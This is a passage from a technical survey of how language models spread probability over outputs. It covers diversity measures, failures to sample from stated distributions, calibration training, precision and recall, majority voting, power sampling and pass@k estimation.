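The pairs establish which prompt should have the larger space, but EigenScore measures the space the model actually has. Yu and colleagues assume that the two are close in size. If a model always picks "pink", whether from a list of two colours or a list of six, its own space has one member both times. An exact measure of that space would rank the prompts equal, and GSSBench would count the tie as a mistake.

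A low accuracy can therefore result from a problem with the measure or with the model. This also complicates comparisons between models, for which Yu and colleagues use the same accuracies. Qwen3-8B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on all six measures in the table, perhaps because its outputs fit the prompts less well or because the measures work less well on it.

Scoring by order makes the assumption less demanding, since the model only needs a larger space where a larger one is right. Yu and colleagues print a few of the raw scores for choices from lists, and we can convert these into probabilities. They describe the two-option choices as uniform, but the split is 48% to 52% between "orange" and "melon" and 3% to 97% between "scooter" and "helicopter". In a list of ten vehicles, "subway" gets 57%, and the effective number of choices is 4.2. The longer list still has the larger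 spread in these examples. Across the whole set of list prompts, however, Llama-8B-Instruct's EigenScores did not separate short lists from long ones well.

A test on real user requests depends less on the assumption. EigenScore with the separate embedding model was, on average, slightly higher for ambiguous requests than for clear ones in all five models tested. A simple cut-off on Llama's scores classified 56% of the requests correctly, about as many as GPT-4o did when asked directly.

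Even an exact measure of the size of a model's output space would miss some errors. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a factual question has an output space of exactly the right size. Detecting that error requires a reference that specifies which outputs are right and, ideally, how often each should occur.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

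Some prompts contain such a reference, for example an instruction to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. The usual measure of error is the total variation distance between the model's distribution *p* and the target *q*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the distributions have no outcome in common.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o the 70/30 instruction in 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time, a distance of 0.30 from the requested distribution. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected the output. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%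 of calls.

The same model could describe these distributions almost perfectly when Jang and colleagues asked it for a list of probabilities, with an average distance of 0.03 over five tasks. Eight ways of asking for a single draw, including step-by-step reasoning, gave distances between 0.43 and 0.52.

Raising the temperature is no remedy. On some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14. A temperature of *T* divides that difference by *T*, so a 70/30 split would need

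$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 16.5,$$

while the programming interface allows at most 2.

The spread of outputs matters when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask a survey question, and treat the reply as one draw from the answers such people would give. Jang and colleagues put 20 opinion questions to five personas, repeating each question 50 times per persona. In 57 of the 100 combinations of persona and question, all 50 replies were the same. Each persona consisted of six attributes, such as age, education and party, which fit many people who disagree with one another, so the replies should vary more than one real person's might.

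On 100 questions with known results from the Pew Research Center, the pooled answers of 100 personas had an average distance of 0.46 from the real distribution. Asking the model once to describe the population's answers reduced the distance to 0.22. Matching the personas to Pew's respondents did not help. On the 25 questions the model described worst, its description was still closer to the real distribution than the personas' answers were (0.34 against 0.49), so a lack of knowledge does not explain the personas' larger error. Varying the option order and question wording between calls reduced the personas' distance to 0.36.

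Post-training makes the problem worse. Base versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters had average distances of 0.19 to 0.20 from stated targets, while their instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The base models were also unreliable, and all three had distances of at least 0.30 on the two targets that gave five options unequal probabilities. These results are also evidence against the assumption behind GSSBench, which Yu and colleagues tested on instruction-tuned models.

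Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability. If the patrol follows this instruction, an attacker who learns its pattern and targets the server it inspects least succeeds 75% of the time. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, each of which inspected its least-inspected server about once in a thousand calls.

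The failure occurs mostly when each draw is a separate call. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro drew digits fairly evenly when the prompt included all its earlier draws, and that strong models could convert a supplied random number into a draw from simple distributions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also reports better results when a model makes many draws in one response. In a task that specified heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the models' heights had standard deviations of only about 1 to 6 cm.

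### Training a model to draw as asked

Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot easily reward a good distribution because it scores one answer at a time, and a single "A" is neither right nor wrong when the instruction asks for a 70/30 split. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average reward, and makes the answers left with a positive value more probable. If every answer received the same reward for how well the group matched the target, subtracting the average would leave zero for each, and the model would learn nothing.

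Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by giving each answer its own share of the blame. Answer *i*, with outcome $x_i$, receives

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target probability and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other answers with the same outcome. Suppose the target is 70/30 and a group of eleven contains ten As and one B. For each A, nine of the ten other answers are also A, so it receives 2(0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. No other answer is B, so the B receives 2(0.3 − 0) = 0.6. After subtraction of the average, the As have −0.09 each and the B has 0.91, so training makes B more probable. Before that subtraction, the expected update reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. But if all eleven answers were A, every result would be zero, so the method needs a model that still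 varies occasionally.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way. For a coin that should land heads with a probability of 0.005, the model's probability of heads was 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. To compare targets fairly, they subtract the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance, and call the remainder excess TV. Training removed 79% of it on most of the training targets. On five families of distributions that the model had never seen in training, the results were more modest:

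| Method | Excess TV | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature, chosen separately for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training the model on opinion polls and on draws from urns reduced excess TV by 80% to 92% on new prompts of the same kinds, but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 2.1 points. It also reduced excess TV by 56% to 69% on versions that left out the probabilities, so that the model had to infer them from the contents of the urn or the respondent's country.

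These experiments differ in what they mean by "describing" a distribution. The small Qwen model could usually name a distribution's family and parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were as inaccurate as its samples. GPT-4o could write out the probabilities correctly. A developer who hopes to replace sampling with a description has to check that the model can describe the distribution accurately.

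Supervised training does not always do as much harm as in this comparison. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters on requests for random numbers. In one version, they converted the target distribution into probabilities for each next token and trained the model to match them. In the other, they trained it on numbers drawn from the target distribution. Both versions reduced sampling error by a median factor of two to four, including on new kinds of distribution. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

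### Why broad distributions are harder to learn

A model's spread of outputs can be wrong even before post-training. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a next-token distribution is harder to learn when more tokens are plausible. They analyse a model's last layer, which turns a vector of length *h* into scores for a vocabulary of *d* tokens, and assume each context has *k* equally likely next tokens.

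The number of contexts the layer can store is roughly proportional to *hd*/*k*, because each context requires *k* associations instead of one. The vector must also be long enough to single out any set of *k* tokens, so *h* must be at least 2*k*. Learning also starts more slowly, because each correct token follows its context only one time in *k*.

The last difficulty is that the training data contain individual tokens, not their probabilities. If only one token can follow, a single example shows the whole distribution. Otherwise, each example pushes the model towards one token and away from others that are equally good. This leaves a lasting error proportional to (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of equally good tokens. The error is zero when *k* is one and reaches 90% of its maximum when *k* is ten.

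To test this, Zucchet and colleagues generated text from the three-word statistics of a collection of children's stories, so that they knew the true probabilities. They trained a small transformer on this text and measured its error by the KL divergence, the average extra surprisal from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Among contexts that occurred equally often, those with a larger effective number of next words had larger errors. The model consistently gave some probability to words that could never follow. Longer vectors helped mainly in ambiguous contexts, as the theory predicts. The predicted slow start did not appear, perhaps because even the shortest training run was already past it.

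Zucchet and colleagues found a similar, though less clean, pattern when they compared OLMo 2 1B with the 13-billion-parameter version on natural text. Because the true distribution is unknown, they used the larger model as an approximation, and that model has its own errors. They expect larger models to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

In these experiments, the base model spreads its probability too widely, while post-training often concentrates it too much. These errors could cancel out in a measure of the spread's size if implausible outputs replaced good ones the model no longer produced.

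### Precision and recall

Two separate scores can tell such errors apart. Let *P* be a reference distribution and *Q* the model's, and let the support of a distribution be the set of outputs it gives any probability. Then

$$\text{precision} = Q(\mathrm{Supp}\,P), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\mathrm{Supp}\,Q)$$

Precision is the chance that the reference allows an output drawn from the model, and recall is the chance that the model can produce an output drawn from the reference.

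Suppose the reference for the invented puzzle gives each of the 40 correct solutions a probability of 0.025. The invented distribution then has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1. A model that always wrote the same correct solution would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.025. A diversity score would favour the invented distribution but would not show that 60% of its outputs are wrong.

Real models give every text some probability, so by this definition their recall is always 1. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, therefore use a version that compares amounts of probability:

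$$\alpha_\lambda = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big), \qquad \beta_\lambda = \sum_x \min\big(P(x),\, Q(x)/\lambda\big)$$

α measures precision when λ is large, and β measures recall when λ is small. At λ = 0.1, an output counts fully towards recall if the model gives it at least a tenth of its reference probability. The invented distribution does this for every correct solution, so its recall is still 1. At λ = 1, recall drops to 0.40 because each solution has a probability of 0.01, below its reference probability of 0.025.

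For long texts, researchers have to estimate both scores from samples. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, turned 4,000 reference texts and 4,000 model outputs into vectors. They drew a ball around each vector, reaching to its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of model outputs that fall inside a reference text's ball, and recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside a model output's ball.

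An example with news articles shows why both precision and recall are needed. The reference is a collection of world news and sport. A collection with only world news has low recall because it lacks half the reference, while one that adds business and science has low precision because those articles fall outside it. Yet the two had almost the same score on MAUVE, a popular single measure of how similar two collections are. On web text, chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models, which is consistent with the narrowing that diversity scores detect.

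Measuring recall can also show when extra variety is useless. Verine and colleagues found that on stories and programming problems, a higher temperature raised recall little or not at all before lowering it. They estimate that about 4% of the vocabulary holds 90% of the probability at a typical point in a story, and about 0.03% in a program. A high temperature moves probability to the other tokens, most of which are wrong.

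They had more success with changes to training. This table shows the estimated scores of OLMo 1B after fine-tuning on stories with different training objectives:

| Objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| GOLD | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| c-Div | 54.2% | 11.9% |
| λ-PR | 81.3% | 12.6% |

GOLD, an older method, multiplies the training signal for each token by the square root of its current probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1, so the model learns little from improbable tokens. With c-Div, the same token gets a weight of about 6.3. λ-PR does not train on tokens that are already probable enough, and here it raised recall with almost no loss of precision. Verine and colleagues warn that their new objectives can be less stable than the standard one.

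Judging a model by precision alone would favor one that always gives the most probable output. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) links precision to the reverse cross-entropy, $-\sum_x Q(x)\log P(x)$, where $Q$ is the model's distribution and $P$ is the reference distribution. It is lower when the model puts its probability on outputs that are likely under the reference, and lowest when the model always produces the reference's most probable output.

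### When there is no reference

Le Bronnec and colleagues had no reference texts for 50 creative requests, such as writing about a dream, so they compared models with one another. With Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Llama's range therefore seems to include nearly everything Mistral writes, plus some texts that Mistral does not produce. The comparison cannot show whether those extra texts are any good.

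Even when reference texts are available, they may also be the wrong standard for comparison. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that if the reference texts are biased, precision and recall may give higher scores to models that reproduce the bias. They suggest calculating the scores separately for different groups of people.

Some requests have no clear reference distribution. The models that Baldelli and colleagues trained on random numbers also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, and it took ten to a hundred times as many first tokens to cover 90% of the probability. But "a random city" could mean that every city is equally likely or that cities with more people come up more often. Nobody can say how much closer the models' answers came to the right distribution without choosing between these readings.

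## Whether more probable answers are more often correct

Measuring precision requires a reference for which outputs are correct. Without one, using the model's own probabilities instead assumes that more probable outputs are more often correct. Whether this holds depends partly on whether we mean the probability of a single string or the total probability of all strings that give the same answer. In the invented distribution, the most probable string is "I don't know" (5%) and the most probable answer is 15 (45%), but the correct answer is 12 (40%).

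The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that reach it, just as semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of texts with the same meaning. The puzzle, not the distribution, determines whether the answer is true.

### Voting over sampled answers

We cannot list every solution that ends in 15, but we can estimate their total probability by sampling. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many worked solutions, extracting the final answer from each, and returning the most common one. They called this self-consistency, and it is a majority vote on the final answer, regardless of each solution's wording or method.

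"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" tested voting among sampled answers on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, greedy decoding got 56.5% right and a vote among 40 samples got 74.4%. The paper's explanation is that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer even when they use different methods, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

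The invented model is an exception to this pattern because its wrong solutions all end in 15. With 40 samples, 15 wins the vote about 60% of the time and the correct answer, 12, wins about a third of the time, with ties making up the rest. With 1,000 samples, 15 wins about 96% of the time. A single sample is right 40% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy here, and adding more votes lowers it further. If 12 had the 45% and 15 the 40%, the same procedure would raise accuracy from 45% to nearly 100%. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as an estimate of the model's answer distribution that settles on the model's top answer as the number of samples grows.

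Giving more weight to more probable solutions did not improve the vote when Wang and colleagues tested PaLM on GSM8K. Weighting each solution by its full probability lowered accuracy from 74.4%, the result of an unweighted vote, to 59.9%. Weighting by the average probability per token gave almost the same accuracy as the unweighted vote, 74.1%, because these averages hardly differed between solutions. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model's probabilities did not separate correct solutions from wrong ones well.

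Weighting each solution's vote by its full probability also counts that probability twice, since more probable solutions already appear more often among the samples. With plain samples, the weighted vote estimates the share each answer would have if we squared the probability of every text and rescaled the results to sum to 1.

### The power distribution

Squaring is one case of a more general operation. The power distribution raises the probability of every whole text to a power α above 1 and rescales:

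$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The power distribution weights a possible next token by raising the probability of each complete text that begins with that token to the power α, then adding the results. A temperature of 1/α applies the same power one token at a time, so it adds the probabilities of those texts before raising the total to the power.

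In the invitation example from the first section, three replies begin with "Maybe" (0.24, 0.18 and 0.18) and two with "No" (0.36 and 0.04). With α = 2, the power distribution gives "Maybe" a weight of 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.18² = 0.122 and "No" a weight of 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131, so the reply opens with "No" 52% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the total probability of each first word, giving weights of 0.6² for "Maybe" and 0.4² for "No", so the reply opens with "Maybe" 69% of the time. The power distribution favours openings that lead to a few very probable texts over openings that lead to many moderately probable ones.

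Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that sampling from a sharpened base model suits reasoning, where a probable early step can leave the model with only improbable ways to continue. They also point to evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on solutions that were already highly probable under the base model. If so, sharpened sampling might achieve much the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), which builds on their work, states the underlying assumption that the more probable continuations of a given prompt tend to be correct.

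Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require a sum over all texts. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only ever compares two texts. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old text *y* with the new text *y*′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

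where *q*(*y*′ | *y*) is the chance of proposing *y*′ when the current text is *y*. After ten attempts it moves on to the next block. In theory, enough attempts would produce samples from the power distribution. On mathematics problems, the program generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

These are some of their results with α = 4. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics problems, HumanEval of programming tasks, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives results for versions of the models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

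| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
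| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics with the Qwen model and beat it on programming with both models. But low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement over plain sampling. For Qwen on MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained.

### When sharpening backfires

The same operation does harm in the invented distribution:

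| Exponent α | "I don't know" | Ends in 12 (correct) | Ends in 15 (wrong) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 30% | 51% | 1% |
| 4 | 77% | 5% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

An exponent of 2 lowers the share of correct outputs from 40% to 30%. The wrong answer's share rises at first because each wrong solution is more probable than each correct one. As the exponent grows further, all the probability moves to the most probable output, "I don't know".

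*When are likely answers right?*, by Zenn and Geiping, has a formula for how sharpening changes the average of any feature *f* of the outputs. If *f*(*y*) is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other, the average is the share of correct outputs, and

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y),\ \log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

A small increase in the exponent therefore raises accuracy only if the correct outputs for that prompt have a higher average log-probability than all outputs for that prompt. In the invented distribution, their average log-probability is slightly lower (the average surprisal is 6.64 bits for correct outputs and 6.60 for all outputs), so even slight sharpening reduces accuracy.

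A drift similar to the one towards "I don't know" also happens in real models. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the power distribution directly, by rewarding each output according to its log-probability under the original model. With an exponent of 4, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs, much as exact searches for the mode often ended at the empty string. The post-trained version did not collapse, and it scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at low temperature. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the method gained two points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA.

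Karan and Du's sampler did not have this problem with length, and its solutions were slightly longer than those from plain sampling. Talwar and colleagues argue that this is because practical samplers never get close to the power distribution. They examined *Power-SMC* (2026), a method that is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's at similar accuracy. It extends many partial texts in parallel and periodically discards some and copies others according to their weights. In a run with 64 partial texts, the final texts came from only six distinct beginnings.

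A cruder rule keeps the four most probable of 16 partial texts after every 64 tokens and copies them. With this rule, the base Qwen model scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% with *Power-SMC* and 63.1% at low temperature. So the gains on this test seem to come from choosing fairly probable texts among a limited number of candidates, which is much weaker than sampling from the power distribution.

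On harder problems, the gains can disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's power sampling with the base model Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students. On the 90 older problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%, and greedy decoding scored 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8% and greedy decoding 13.3%. Across the AIME problems, power sampling raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

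Sharpening and voting each help on some tests, and *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) examines combining them. The study drew eight samples per problem from three models, on three benchmarks covering code, olympiad mathematics and physics. It compared a plain vote with one that imitates an exponent of 4 by multiplying each sample's vote by the cube of its probability. If the log-probabilities of two solutions differ by 2, the more probable one then counts about 400 times as much, so a single solution can decide the vote.

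Weighting the votes by probability did worse than counting them equally in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% from taking only the first sample. The weighted vote still beat a single sample in seven of the nine combinations, so probability carried some information about correctness, but usually less than counting the answers did.

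Weighting can also help the strongest wrong answer more than the correct one, which is the effect the paper's title refers to. For one model on the mathematics problems, weighting raised the typical share of correct solutions from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's typical lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 percentage points to −7.2. Yang and colleagues also note that the same exponent affects some problems far more than others, depending on how widely the log-probabilities of their solutions vary. Their remedy ranks the solutions to each problem by probability and limits how much the top ones can gain. It did better than plain voting in five cases, equally well in one and worse in three, and no difference exceeded 1.5 points.

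Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, also got better results by relying less on the weights. They changed *Power-SMC* to keep more low-weight partial solutions, and chose the answer by a vote among the finished texts instead of drawing one text by weight. The new version matched or beat the original in 14 of 15 settings. They attribute the gain in accuracy to the vote.

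### Comparing questions and comparing answers

Zenn and Geiping's study was a broader test of whether probability predicts correctness. It covered six benchmarks and eight decoding methods. Two of the methods approximate the power distribution, two look for the mode, and the other four, including low temperature and top-p truncation, adjust one token at a time. The paper gives the number of models as both 12 and 14, but the models it lists come to 14, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Zenn and Geiping looked for the relationship at four levels:

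| What they compared | Whether higher probability went with more correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in one benchmark | Often, most strongly in mathematics |
| Different settings of one decoding method | About as often as not |
| Different decoding methods | Not consistently |
| Repeated answers to one question | No, on average, except in mathematics |

To compare answers to different questions, a model's answers were sorted by log-probability into ten equal groups, and each group's average log-probability was correlated with its accuracy. On MATH500, the correlation was nearly perfect for the base model Qwen3-8B. Averaging within groups removes most of the scatter, so this does not show that probability predicts almost perfectly whether an individual answer is correct. Post-trained models mostly had positive correlations on all six benchmarks.

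The clearest exception was IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its reply. Base models had negative and often large correlations on this test, so their more probable replies were more often wrong. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models had seen few examples of instruction following, or failed to distinguish a likely continuation from one that also obeyed the instructions. The correlation was small but positive for post-trained models.

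The link between probability and correctness was also stronger where the model was more accurate. Across benchmarks, methods and models, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of this link was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Training a weak model on its own most probable answers could therefore reinforce its mistakes.

Changing a method's settings, for example by drawing more candidates and keeping the most probable, almost always produced more probable texts, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when the researchers picked each method's best setting after seeing the results.

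They drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and correlated log-probability with correctness among answers to the same question. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. They tended to be higher for questions that the model usually got right. A low temperature removes most improbable text, so this test cannot rule out that probability separates sensible answers from gibberish. But it suggests that among sensible answers to the same question, the more probable ones are usually no more reliable.

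Probability can predict correctness across questions without predicting it among the answers to a single question. Suppose that a model's answers to an easy question all have a surprisal near 20 bits and are right 90% of the time, while its answers to a hard question are all near 200 bits and right 10% of the time. If we pool the answers, the more probable ones are much more often correct. But probability doesn't help us choose among the answers to either question, because it reflects how hard the question is. In the real data, the rank correlations between questions hardly changed when Zenn and Geiping used the average log-probability per token, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise just because hard questions often need longer solutions.

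Sharpening can only move probability between answers to the same question, so it depends on the more probable of those answers being more often correct, which is usually not the case. In the study, this relationship was positive on average only on MATH500, the benchmark where power sampling has its best-known successes. Voting among samples from the power distribution also mostly beat ordinary voting on MATH500, but it mostly did worse on GPQA and a general knowledge test.

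### When probability can stand in for correctness

An answer's total probability is a better guide to correctness than the probability of a single string, at least for some models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 plain samples for each question, grouped them by answer, and treated the top answer's share as the model's confidence. A calibrated model's top answer is right, for example, on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share. In over 650 tests on mathematics and factual questions, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size.

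They explain this by the way base models learn. Suppose a model's top answer has a 70% share on a group of questions but is right for only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every text with that answer would then improve the model's predictions. Training should make this correction if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be divided. This prediction is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were poorly calibrated. On GSM8K, their top answer was almost always right, but its share was much smaller than its accuracy. Post-trained models were often overconfident, which fits the explanation because training for reward doesn't include this correction.

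Zenn and Geiping found string probability more informative in post-trained models. This does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured the probability of answers rather than of strings. A base model can divide its probability between answers in the right proportions even when the probabilities of individual strings mostly reflect length and wording.

Probability can therefore help someone decide which of a model's answers to check first, provided that tests on similar questions with known answers have shown that more probable answers are more often correct for that model and task. Choosing the most frequent of several answers to one question usually works better than comparing the probabilities of their texts, but it fails when the most frequent answer is wrong. To choose a decoding method or its settings, a developer has to measure accuracy directly. The experiments on sharpening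 mostly used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the link between probability and correctness may be stronger in more accurate models.

If the model were perfectly calibrated, an answer with a 45% share would be right for 45% of such questions, and the invented puzzle would be among the 55% for which such an answer is wrong.

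## Whether a correct answer is within reach of sampling

Voting and sharpening each produce a single answer, and on the invented puzzle both produce a wrong one. Someone who can check answers can instead draw several samples, test each one and keep any that passes, so they need only one correct sample.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

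$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In the invented distribution, *p* is 0.40, so pass@1 is 0.40 and pass@10 is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.994. Ten samples almost always include a correct solution, even though the mode and the majority answer are both wrong.

For a real model, we don't know *p*. We could draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones and use *c*/*n* in place of *p*, but the resulting estimate is too low on average. Suppose we draw two samples from the invented distribution to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.64. We get no correct answers 36% of the time, one 48% of the time and two 16% of the time. The formula then gives 0, 0.75 and 1 respectively, for an average of 0.52.

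The standard estimator avoids this error by counting groups. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose *k* of the *n* samples, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these groups contain only wrong answers. The share of groups with at least one correct answer is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Any *k* of the samples are *k* independent draws from the model, so each group of *k* contains a correct answer with probability pass@k. The average over the groups therefore has an expected value of pass@k, which makes the estimator unbiased. In the example it gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.64 when weighted by their probabilities.

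Researchers often set *n* to the largest *k* they report, because sampling takes a lot of compute. At that *k*, the estimate for each problem is 1 if the model solved it at least once and 0 otherwise, so one lucky sample in a thousand can change the estimate from 0 to 1.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a model needs for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws *N* outputs and returns the one with the highest score. If the score is simply right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds exactly when at least one sample is correct, so its success rate is pass@N. They compare the model's distribution, $\hat\pi$, with a reference distribution of good responses, $\pi$:

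$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

We draw a prompt, draw a good response to it from the reference, and check whether the model gives that response at most 1/*N* of its reference probability. Cov_N is how often this happens, so a low value is good, despite the name. The values for all *N* make up the coverage profile.

Suppose again that the reference for the invented puzzle gives each of the 40 correct solutions a probability of 0.025. The model gives each one 0.01, so the ratio is 2.5 for every solution. Cov_2 is therefore 1 and Cov_3 is 0. The relaxed version of recall described earlier compares the same two probabilities.

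An example shows why best-of-N depends on this profile. Suppose that for 10% of the reference's responses, the model's probability is at most 1/(2*N*) times the reference's, and that a task accepts only those responses. The reference succeeds at this task 10% of the time, while one sample from the model succeeds with probability at most 0.10/(2*N*). Drawing *N* samples can raise that at most *N*-fold, to 5%. In general, there is some task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N.

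In the other direction, Chen and colleagues also prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, 2*M* ln(1/ε) samples are enough to keep the shortfall on any task below Cov_M + ε. For *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes 922 samples.

### What cross-entropy misses

Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy, the average surprisal it assigns to the reference texts. Subtracting the reference's entropy leaves the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π̂), where π is the reference distribution and π̂ is the model's. The coverage profile measures how often this log ratio exceeds log *N*. This matters because the average can improve while a minority of good responses becomes too unlikely to sample in practice.

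Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that had to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections between numbered nodes arranged in layers, and the model had to write a path from the first layer to the last. Every graph had four valid paths, but the training data showed only one. In 90% of the graphs, wherever the path could continue through either of two nodes, it took an even-numbered node in even-numbered layers and an odd-numbered node in odd-numbered layers. In the other 10% it did the opposite. Each prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

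During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, because the model fitted the common rule better by giving up the rare one. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small *N*, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large *N*, where the version of the model with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one to keep.

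A simplified calculation shows the conflict. Suppose the model knows both rules, cannot tell which one applies, and picks the common rule with a fixed probability:

| Chance of picking the common rule | Cross-entropy (bits) | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
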